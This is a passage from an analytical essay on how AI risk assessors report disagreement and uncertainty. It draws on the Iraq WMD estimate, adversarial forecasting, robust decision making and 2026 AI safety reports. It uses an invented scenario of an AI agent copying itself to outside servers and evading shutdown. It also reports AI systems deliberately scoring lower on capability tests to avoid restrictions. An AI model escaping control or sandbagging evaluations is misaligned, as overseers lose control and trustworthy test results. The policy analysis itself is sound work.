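INR also called reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The people assembling the estimate were in a hurry and accidentally put this objection in the section on aluminium tubes, the subject of a separate argument. Someone reading the pages on uranium could easily miss it.

Later documents left the dissents out. In December 2002, two assessments of Iraq's weapons declaration repeated the claims about tubes and uranium. Their titles included "U.S. analysis", although INR and the Department of Energy disagreed with the tubes claim and INR doubted the uranium claim. One of the assessments went to the President, according to *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, part of a Senate committee's inquiry.

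The public version of the estimate was also worded more confidently than the secret one. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate*, from the same inquiry, compares the two texts, and the public version lacks the opening words "We judge that". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* that the Senate panel concluded that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Searches after the 2003 invasion did not find the weapons.

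INR's analysts based their doubts about the uranium on reasons that others could check, so they were not simply a lucky minority. For example, the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* explains that an international consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry, which made a secret sale unlikely.

The secret estimate did contain the dissents, so recording them wasn't enough. An AI assessor can make a dissent harder to lose by putting it in the same sentence as the claim. If the estimate had said "Most agencies think Iraq has restarted its nuclear programme, but the State Department's analysts find the evidence unconvincing," somebody would have had to cut the dissent deliberately for it to be lost. ICD 203 now requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies, but it doesn't specify where in the text.

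### Finding out why forecasters differ

The assessor can also get the two sides to work out together why they disagree, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 concerned participants, all subject experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

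The forecasts concerned an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions did not cause all of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

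Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change what one side of a disagreement concludes, and in this study most of the questions would have answers by 2030. One of their illustrations is a concerned participant who starts at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would move her to 6.2% and a no to 29.7%. Her average after the answer is still her starting figure, as it has to be if she is consistent:

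0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A question that would leave her at 25% either way would be useless as a crux, however interesting the answer.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would be reassured that years of progress had passed without these abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

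Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and signs of AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, both popular subjects, were poor cruxes.

The participants agreed more about the distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a large fall in population or well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and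 the median sceptic by 2450.

The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but a reader who saw only that figure would not learn that the two groups disagree, or why. They mostly disagree about how fast the world can change, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. An official who knows this can ask which of those things her policy would affect. She would also learn that some sceptics found their own figures alarming, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

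The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. The forecasts are also from 2023, before the Hugging Face incident gave the sceptics something closer to the real demonstrations they had asked for. An assessor using these cruxes now would have to ask both sides again.

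Small changes of mind seem to be common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% considered the question too complicated for a simple answer. Some respondents learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which can be more useful for a risk report than agreement.

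Most assessors cannot assign 22 people to this work for eight weeks, but they can start with the smaller task of sorting disagreements by type. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, divides the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The assessor can remove a definitional difference by rewording the question and may be able to measure a factual one. A causal difference, such as whether an escaped copy can earn money, is structural uncertainty, and the report should describe the missing or disputed link. The official should settle moral differences, such as how much risk is acceptable.

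### What the assessor still has to judge

Reporting only that the models disagree is attractive to an assessor who fears blame, because no later event can prove that statement wrong. But it leaves the official to weigh four technical models that she understands less well than the assessor does. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the same should apply here. The assessor should report the disagreement along with the estimate she would use herself, labeled as her own judgment.

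A list of estimates can also make a careless model look as respectable as a careful one. Suppose somebody builds a model F over a weekend, and it gives the catastrophe a 90% probability. F alone would widen the reported range from "0.1% to 20%" to "0.1% to 90%". Similarly, a company that wants to delay a regulation could pay for a model with a tiny estimate, then quote the assessor's report as proof that experts disagree.

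Counting a dissent's supporters is a poor defence, because readers who did so in 2002 would have ignored INR. It is better to ask what the dissent is based on. Model F, like a scenario, should be included only if its builder can state the steps that lead to its 90% estimate, so that critics can dispute them. The report should also print the evidence rating beside each estimate, so that readers can see that F's rating is worse. A model whose builder can't state the steps could still get a line in an appendix, with the reason for leaving it out.

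As with screening rules, the assessor should make these choices in advance. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to decide early which subjects need a range of views and which need a collective view. They also suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it. A team that discusses its estimates before writing them down may have little disagreement left to report.

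In the five-model example, the assessor could write a paragraph like the one below. The numbers and the reasons for the models' differences are invented.

> Four of our five risk models include a scenario in which an AI agent copies itself to an outside server, keeps running beyond anyone's control and causes £100 billion of damage within ten years. They give it probabilities of 0.1% (model B), 1% (C), 5% (D) and 20% (E). Model A cannot represent the scenario, so its results are not evidence either way. The estimates differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether a copy could pay for computers and avoid a shutdown for months. Company tests show that agents can get out, but nobody has tested whether they could survive outside. The evidence is therefore limited, and agreement is low. If you have to decide now, we would use 6.5%, the average of the four estimates,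 although the team behind model B stands by 0.1% because it expects computer-rental companies to find any copy within days. Our figure is above the 2% at which the £2 billion safeguard pays for itself, but without model E it would be only 2.03%. We plan to test how quickly rental companies find a planted copy. We would lower our figure if they find it within days and raise it if they don't.

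## The case for testing decisions against every scenario

The average in the assessor's sample paragraph would barely justify the safeguard if model E were left out. The official could spend months asking whether E should be included, or she could look for a policy that turns out tolerably well whichever model is right. If she finds one, she can adopt it without resolving the disagreement among the models.

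Researchers at RAND developed a method for this search around 2000 and called it robust decision making. As Lempert (2019) describes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the analyst starts with a proposed policy and uses models to look for futures in which it fails. Analysts usually work in the opposite order, first predicting the future and then choosing the action that suits the prediction.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force sailed south. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Lempert thinks they should have asked whether the simulations could help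 Britain decide which forces to send and how to use them. An AI risk model that cannot predict a catastrophe might still help an official compare two policies.

There is also a political argument for the reversed order. When the case for a policy rests on a prediction, opponents can attack the prediction without discussing the policy, even if the policy is sounder. For example, a company that dislikes the safeguard would only have to cast doubt on model E.

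### Finding where a policy fails

The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* describes the procedure in three steps: testing a policy over many plausible futures, identifying the conditions in which it fails, and using those conditions to design a better policy. The escaped copy can serve as an example, again with invented numbers.

The official proposes that every AI company monitor its networks for escape attempts, and she wants fewer than one surviving copy in ten years. An analyst expects 150 attempts over that time. As in the first event tree, network controls fail to stop 20% of the attempts that monitoring misses. Nobody knows how many attempts monitoring will miss or how many escaped copies will survive, so the analyst tries three values for each and calculates the expected number of surviving copies:

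| Attempts that monitoring misses | If 1% of escaped copies survive | If 25% survive | If 90% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 |

The policy misses its goal in four of the nine combinations. It fails whenever 90% of copies survive, however good the monitoring is, and never fails when only 1% survive, so its main weakness is outside the AI companies.

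Better monitoring would not help much, because halving the share of attempts that it misses would still leave three failures. The official could instead require companies that rent out computers to check their customers. If the checks cut the survival rate to a tenth, the policy would fail only in the combination in the bottom right corner. This gives her a better policy without requiring anyone to agree on either percentage.

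The analyst then looks for cases outside the table that would defeat the new policy. For example, a copy might run on stolen computers, which customer checks wouldn't stop. The analyst can only test cases that somebody has thought of, and the same is true of missing links.

Real applications use many more combinations of assumptions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a study in which Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon emissions. They simulated an economy of many different energy users and compared taxes alone, subsidies alone and the two together. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a far larger number, and the researchers then varied the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice of policy.

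They found that taxes and subsidies together could work better than taxes alone if users had different preferences and either the technologies offered increasing returns as they spread or users could learn about them by adopting them. A government can investigate whether those conditions hold without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

### Acting early or waiting

Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, which is how much worse the policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there. If L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in scenario s, then:

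Regret(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any available policy gives in s

Under the minimax regret rule, the official finds each policy's largest regret across all the scenarios and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The £2 billion safeguard prevented the whole catastrophe, but most policies only reduce the damage. In a more realistic case, the official can act early or wait. The losses in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. Acting early leads to a loss of 10, plus another 20 if the catastrophe occurs. Waiting leads to a loss of 500 if the catastrophe occurs and no loss otherwise.

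| Policy | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | Loss 10, regret 10 | Loss 30, regret 0 | 10 |
| Wait | Loss 0, regret 0 | Loss 500, regret 470 | 470 |

Under minimax regret she acts early. To minimise expected loss instead, she would need a probability p. Acting early is better when 10 + 20p is less than 500p, or when p is above about 2.1%. In the five-model example, she would wait if she used the logarithmic pool (1.9%) and act early if she used the mean (6.5%). Minimax regret doesn't use the models' estimates, so she doesn't have to choose between the two formulas.

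That is also its weakness. She would get the same advice if every model put the catastrophe at one in a billion. A less extreme version uses the estimates without combining them. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Lempert and two colleagues suggested in 2003 that analysts could test policies against a set of plausible probability distributions as well as a set of scenarios. In the five-model example, the official would calculate the expected losses as if each model in turn were right:

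| If this model is right | Expected loss from acting early | Expected loss from waiting | Regret from acting early | Regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.1%) | 10.02 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| C (1%) | 10.2 | 5 | 5.2 | 0 |
| D (5%) | 11 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| E (20%) | 14 | 100 | 0 | 86 |

Acting early is still the better choice under this version, with a largest regret of 9.5 compared with 86 for waiting. It would be the better choice even without model E, because waiting would have a regret of 14 if model D were right. Only someone who rejected both D and E would wait. This version also gives sensible advice when every estimate is tiny, but the official has to decide which models are plausible enough to count.

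### Preparing now and acting on a warning

A third option is to make plans now and act only if a warning sign appears. Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this in the RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, as a source of scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. They add that an official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether her policy would change that chance, so forecasters should also estimate what would happen under different policies.

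Governments should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before the systems are released. Help for displaced workers can respond to measured job losses, if the government has already built the means to deliver it.

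Suppose planning adds a loss of 3, which the official bears even when there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe is coming and the warning arrives in time, she loses 33, compared with 30 for acting early. Her regret is 3 in both cases, so preparing is better than acting early. But if the catastrophe can also arrive without a usable warning, she can lose 503 by preparing, a regret of 473, and acting early is again the better choice. Irving's argument that the best evidence will come too late is a reason to include that last scenario.

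Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means even as AI systems cross it. The review therefore values indicators mainly as a way to organise continuing assessment. But if officials can respond to a trigger just by discussing it, preparing may be no different from waiting. Officials could guard against this by promising to publish a decision, with reasons, within a month of the trigger.

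The review also holds that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, because officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. This suits robust decision making, in which analysts can turn disputes about facts or theories into scenarios to test that an average would hide.

The review discloses that three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of it. Their drafts sometimes cited papers that didn't exist and overstated how confident the sources were. The human researchers watched for blind spots that the language models might share, and saw no systematic bias in the errors they caught. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but three of those organisations made the language models that drafted it.

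### Disputes about which scenarios to include

Critics can object that the method only replaces a disagreement about probabilities with one about which scenarios to test. The choice of scenarios can determine the result. If the assessor leaves out the catastrophe, the first loss table has only the "no catastrophe" column. The loss is then 0 for waiting and 10 for acting early, so the method favors waiting.

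An extreme scenario can determine the decision just as easily. An opponent of early action might add one in which hasty rules block the AI tools that protect hospitals and power stations, and an attack that those tools would have stopped causes a loss of 600. Waiting causes no loss in that scenario. The largest regret from acting early rises to 600, which exceeds the 470 from waiting, so the official waits without anyone having to estimate how likely either disaster is.

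The opponent could cite Sarma and colleagues for the mechanism, since they list damage to defensive AI tools among the risks of premature regulation. They also warn that people who weigh preparing too much against preparing too little can justify almost any level of precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is chosen. Take the first loss table again and add a policy of racing ahead, which gains 500 if there is no catastrophe and loses 2,000 if there is one. Its largest regret is 1,970, so the official rejects it. But the gain she could have had raises the regret of the other two policies if there is no catastrophe, to 510 for acting early and 500 for waiting. These are now their largest regrets, so she waits instead of acting early.

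Counting failures instead of looking at the worst one reintroduces probabilities. The monitoring policy failed in four of nine combinations, but that 44% is not the chance of failure, because it depends on which rows and columns the analyst chose. Another column with a high survival rate would have raised it. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to a 1972 paper that measured a decision's robustness by the share of acceptable outcomes it keeps open. The paper acknowledged that this is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely. An analyst who counted failures to avoid doubtful probabilities would therefore be relying on equal probabilities that nobody had defended.

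Defenders of the method can reply that every approach depends on somebody's list of scenarios. A pooled probability also leaves out unmodelled catastrophes, and readers can't see the omission from the number. In a loss table, anyone can add or delete a scenario and see whether the choice changes. Here, that test shows that the decision depends on the 600 scenario, and the assessor can require it to meet the same entry conditions as the escaped copy. Its author would have to explain which rule blocks which tools and where the 600 comes from.

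They also reply that robust decision making doesn't require minimax regret. Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. They generally look for a policy with small regret over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret has to be, so the official must choose a limit herself.

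If her limit is 15, acting early passes in the original table but fails once the scenario with a loss of 600 is included. Waiting fails either way. With no acceptable policy left, she has to revise one, perhaps by exempting defensive tools from the new rules. If the exemption cuts the loss in that scenario to 12, acting early passes again. She has improved the policy by testing it against her opponent's scenario, which she could not have done by averaging that scenario with the others.

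This reply assumes that a good revision exists. When every policy fails badly in at least one scenario, the official has to ask how likely each failure is, and she must again rely on the models' estimates. There is also little evidence that the method leads to better decisions in practice. Lempert and his colleagues accepted that somebody would have to test this, and Mogensen and Thorstad judged in 2020 that the tools were too new to have a suitable track record.

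### Asking each expert for a scenario

Central bankers face a similar problem. Staff at the US Federal Reserve write scenarios such as a credit crunch, usually without probabilities. They also produce probability distributions for economic growth, but these don't explain what would cause a recession. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that members of the committee that sets interest rates work with staff to design scenarios based on each member's preferred economic model and assumptions.

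Such scenarios would show why members disagree. They may expect different shocks, expect the same shock to have different effects, or agree on both but weigh inflation and unemployment differently. A single forecast from each member would hide this last difference. For AI, model E's team could write a scenario in which an escaped copy pays for its computers and survives for months, and model B's team could write one in which rental companies find it within days.

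Adrian and colleagues then look for missing scenarios. They calculate the weighted mixture of scenarios that comes closest to a reference distribution, which is a separate estimate of how likely each outcome is. If even the best mixture fits badly, the list of scenarios is probably incomplete.

They tried this on the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, shortly before the financial crisis became severe. Staff had written seven alternatives to their main forecast for the domestic economy. In the worst of them, a credit crunch, the economy shrank by 0.4% in 2008. The New York Fed's distribution implied a 25% chance that it would shrink. The best mixture of the scenarios overlapped with that distribution by only about 69%, compared with 96% in a similar exercise for the calmer conditions of December 2018. All the 2007 scenarios came from one model, which lacked the bank runs and forced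 sales that amplify a financial crisis. A committee member who preferred a different model might have supplied a scenario that included them.

The test works only if the reference includes the danger. A survey of professional forecasters at the time implied a 7% chance that the economy would shrink. When Adrian and colleagues used that survey as the reference, the credit crunch received a weight of about 1% rather than 24%, and the scenarios seemed to lack optimistic outcomes instead. They recommend reporting the results under each reference when policymakers disagree about which to use. An assessor of AI catastrophes has no reference with a record of success, so she could ask each team for a scenario but couldn't rely on this test to check whether the list was complete.

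The weights aren't generally probabilities either, and Adrian and colleagues stress that their method is not a decision rule. The official would still have to compare policies across the scenarios. She couldn't average the policies that suit each scenario, because a policy can change what happens. If one scenario called for customer checks at every computer-rental company and another called for none, checking half the companies could send the escaped copies to the other half.

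## How current AI risk reports choose scenarios and state uncertainty

To test a policy against every scenario, an official first needs a list of scenarios, which she will probably take from a published report. Four assessments from 2026 are examples of such reports.

More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second in a series that governments started after an AI safety summit in 2023. The report's scenarios for AI progress come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In June 2026, two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. The trade publication IDM summarised the study's results. In July 2026, the Independent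 International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report for all UN member states.

For each assessment, the official can ask which disputed scenarios the writers included, how they expressed likelihood and confidence, and whether she can see who disagrees.

### Choosing risks because the evidence is thin

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, aims to help governments with the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may not work or may do harm, but if they wait for more evidence, they may act too late. The dilemma is worst where scientists understand the risks least, so the report concentrates on "emerging risks", which come from the most capable AI systems. It leaves out bias, copyright, privacy and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

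This is nearly the opposite of choosing risks by the strength of their evidence. Bengio and colleagues cover some well-documented dangers, such as cyberattacks that use AI, but they didn't treat thin evidence as a reason to exclude a risk.

The most disputed risk in their report is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts they cite think this could end in human extinction. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and have been deployed where they have the opportunity, such as on a cloud computing service. One relevant ability is making and maintaining copies of themselves, so the escaped copy in the earlier event tree could become a case of loss of control. But Bengio and colleagues don't trace any particular case from start to finish, and they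 list the lack of detailed threat modelling (working out how a harm would come about) among the gaps in the evidence.

They use the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AI systems still need a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows and AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues and they can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates and they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

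These scenarios describe what AI systems will be able to do but include no harms. An official worried about escaped copies would have to work out for herself how the danger differs between the second scenario and the third. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* would help her more, because its five scenarios combine three rates of progress with other uncertainties, including whether AI stays controllable and whether countries cooperate.

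The OECD paper also includes a variant of the fourth scenario in which AI systems exceed the most capable humans at most or all tasks. Hobbs and colleagues call this variant speculative, but they don't think the evidence is strong enough to discount it. Bengio and colleagues reprint the four main scenarios without the variants. A reader of their report could easily assume that somebody had considered superintelligence by 2030 and rejected it, when the variant was probably lost in shortening the OECD paper.

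The UN panel lists near-term, medium-term and long-term developments instead of alternative scenarios. The list ends with AI agents that improve themselves and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data, but its list doesn't include the possibility that progress stops. So reports can also leave out scenarios that aren't catastrophes. A government deciding whether to build power stations for data centres needs to consider a stall in progress as much as an acceleration.

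### When a test cannot rule out a danger

AI companies have used a different rule for including scenarios, one that doesn't require showing that a system would contribute to harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new AI systems because tests couldn't rule out that the systems would help novices develop biological weapons.

This rule resembles Betz's proposal to report whatever nobody has shown to be impossible, but it is much narrower because the company has named a specific ability and tested for it. The rule also makes sense when the burden of extra safeguards is small compared with the harm they are meant to prevent.

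The rule works only if a test can rule the danger out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system could help a novice make a weapon, and a test would reveal this ability 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

Now suppose that half of the AI systems with this ability would hide it during the test. The test would then detect the ability only 45% of the time, and if it found nothing, there would still be about a 12% chance that the system has the ability. A company that adds safeguards whenever this chance is above 5% would add them in this second case but not in the first, even though the test result is the same.

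The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Bengio and colleagues describe some experiments in which AI systems scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. AI systems have also become better at telling a test from real use. A company that reports finding no danger therefore has to explain why it thinks its tests would have detected the danger if it existed.

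The UN panel points out that developers also define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. The EU leaves them room to choose too, because it does not define its "state of the art" standard. So two companies could get the same test result and reach different conclusions about whether to report a danger.

### Numbers for progress, words for catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They say its likelihood is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, and that some experts consider it implausible while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention. That description fits both model B's 0.1% and model E's 20%, so an official with a 2% threshold can't tell from it whether the risk exceeds that threshold.

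The reports do give probabilities for AI progress. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Officials can learn what to watch for from that last estimate, but not from a single probability of catastrophe.

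A median forecast reported without the spread doesn't show how much forecasters disagreed. Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast that gave AI systems an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but progress was clearly faster than the median forecaster expected. Without the spread, a reader can't tell whether any forecasters expected progress this fast.

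Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the OECD scenarios because they think the future of AI is too uncertain. Their paper still gives some information about likelihood from interviews with nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All nine also thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match humans even within decades.

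Bengio and colleagues don't repeat this beside the four scenarios. They write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. That can be true if the experts are split between the two middle scenarios, but a reader who sees four scenarios and no probabilities may assume each has a 25% chance. A sentence about what the nine experts expected would have helped, with a warning that the sample is small and that the interviewers didn't ask for probabilities.

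The OECD paper also sets out evidence for and against its scenarios. Against acceleration, it mentions that AI systems often struggle to generalise beyond their training data and that shortages of energy or computing power could hold research back even if AI writes the code. An official can check these points over time and move the scenario up or down her list.

A range can also mislead when it looks narrow but implies very different outcomes. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software task that AI agents can complete. If an agent can do half-hour tasks now, then in four years it could do tasks of about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) at the slower rate, or about 2,000 hours (about a year) at the faster one. The panel could have avoided misleading readers by giving the range for the outcome as well as for the rate.

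The panel handles the economy better. It reports that conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey in which the median forecast for the United States was productivity growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, or about 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement in that survey was between people who assumed the same rate of AI progress. So an official who wants to know about jobs would gain little from a better forecast of AI's abilities, and should ask how employers and workers will respond to those abilities.

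Even these figures need checking before use. In the main text, the panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it describes the same figure as overall productivity growth, some of which would presumably happen without AI.

### What "more than 10%" means

The MIT researchers asked experts for probabilities of catastrophe using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others reasoned, and then revise their answers. The panel had three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

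The result depends heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which was any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss call for very different responses, but a single probability covers both. IDM also mentions the earlier tournament, where the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%. A reader who compared the two figures might think experts had become much more alarmed, but an event could meet the MIT definition without killing anyone.

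The 24 probabilities also don't give a total. If 18 separate risks each had exactly a 10% chance, and none affected the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the same event would trigger all 18, the chance would be only 10%. The true figure should lie in between, because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are separate items, but an AI system that helped someone attack a power grid could belong to both. A minister can't learn from the list how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a newspaper could defend almost any figure in that range.

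IDM describes the spread of the severity estimates only in words. The experts divided their probability between moderate and catastrophic harm, which IDM interprets as uncertainty about how bad the harm would be, not about whether it would happen. IDM doesn't say whether the 10% is a mean or a median. In the five-model example, the mean was 6.5% and the median was 3%, and a few experts with very high estimates could create a similar gap here.

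The experts disagreed more clearly about priorities. When the researchers asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. That is only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random. An official should be cautious about a headline such as "experts name cyberattacks as the top AI risk", because almost three-quarters of the panel left that risk out of their top three.

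The panel came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. It was broader than the groups in most AI forecasting studies, but it wasn't a random sample of any population. People who agree to spend three rounds judging AI risks may be more worried about them than their colleagues are. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this kind of selection is behind high estimates. A report could partly test for it by giving separate results for people who work on AI risk and people who don't.

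The study also estimated the risks assuming that people adopt cost-effective safeguards. All 24 risks became less likely but stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. These estimates are the most relevant to the official's decision because she controls some of the safeguards. They would be even more useful if she could see which safeguards lowered which risk.

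### Firm claims on uncertain evidence

Readers can't judge from any of this how good the evidence is. Climate scientists would add a confidence rating, but Bengio and colleagues instead end each topic with an informative description of the gaps in the evidence. For loss of control, they admit that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether and how the abilities of today's AI systems would become dangerous.

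Bengio and colleagues discuss gaps in the evidence separately from the claims those gaps affect. In the summary, they state that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control. In their chapter on capabilities, they explain that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that an AI system can't perform a dangerous task. Both statements may be right, but someone who reads only the summary gets a firm claim without learning that such claims are hard to establish.

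Some of the evidence for that claim was already becoming outdated. The report illustrates AI systems' ability to copy themselves with test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, though it lists newer systems from the same companies elsewhere. It uses only evidence published before December 2025, so it couldn't cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. This doesn't show that the claim was wrong, but if the claim had a confidence rating and a date beside it, an official reading it in October 2026 would know to ask for newer tests.

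### Whether readers can see who disagrees

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control, and explain why. Some sceptics think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. More generally, experts disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. This breakdown helps officials because they have some power over where AI systems are used. They can restrict which systems get access to power grids or cloud computing without waiting for experts to agree about abilities and behaviour.

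A minister reading the report can't see who holds which view. Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who have warned publicly about extinction. So the contributors included people on opposite sides of the argument, but the disclaimer says only that the report doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views. Readers can find the arguments through the references, though few ministers will. Even so, the sceptical view is in the same paragraph as the alarming one, where a hurried reader is likely to see it.

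The UN panel has an explicit mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but it reports no disagreement in its passages on loss of control. It writes that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage it. The panel doesn't mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible.

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this a week after the report came out, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus" and reduced disagreement to a note that no member endorses every point. The panel's wording is even less informative than that, because it says only that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open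 whether anybody disagreed with anything.

The criticism is fair for loss of control but less so for the economy, where the panel shows how far the forecasts differ and what the forecasters disagree about. Economists publish rival estimates, which a panel can list. For loss of control, the members would have had to write down their own disagreements, and 40 people publishing one text will more easily agree on a sentence that none of them objects to. Some of those disagreements emerged in September, when panel members spoke publicly about how to discuss AI risks.

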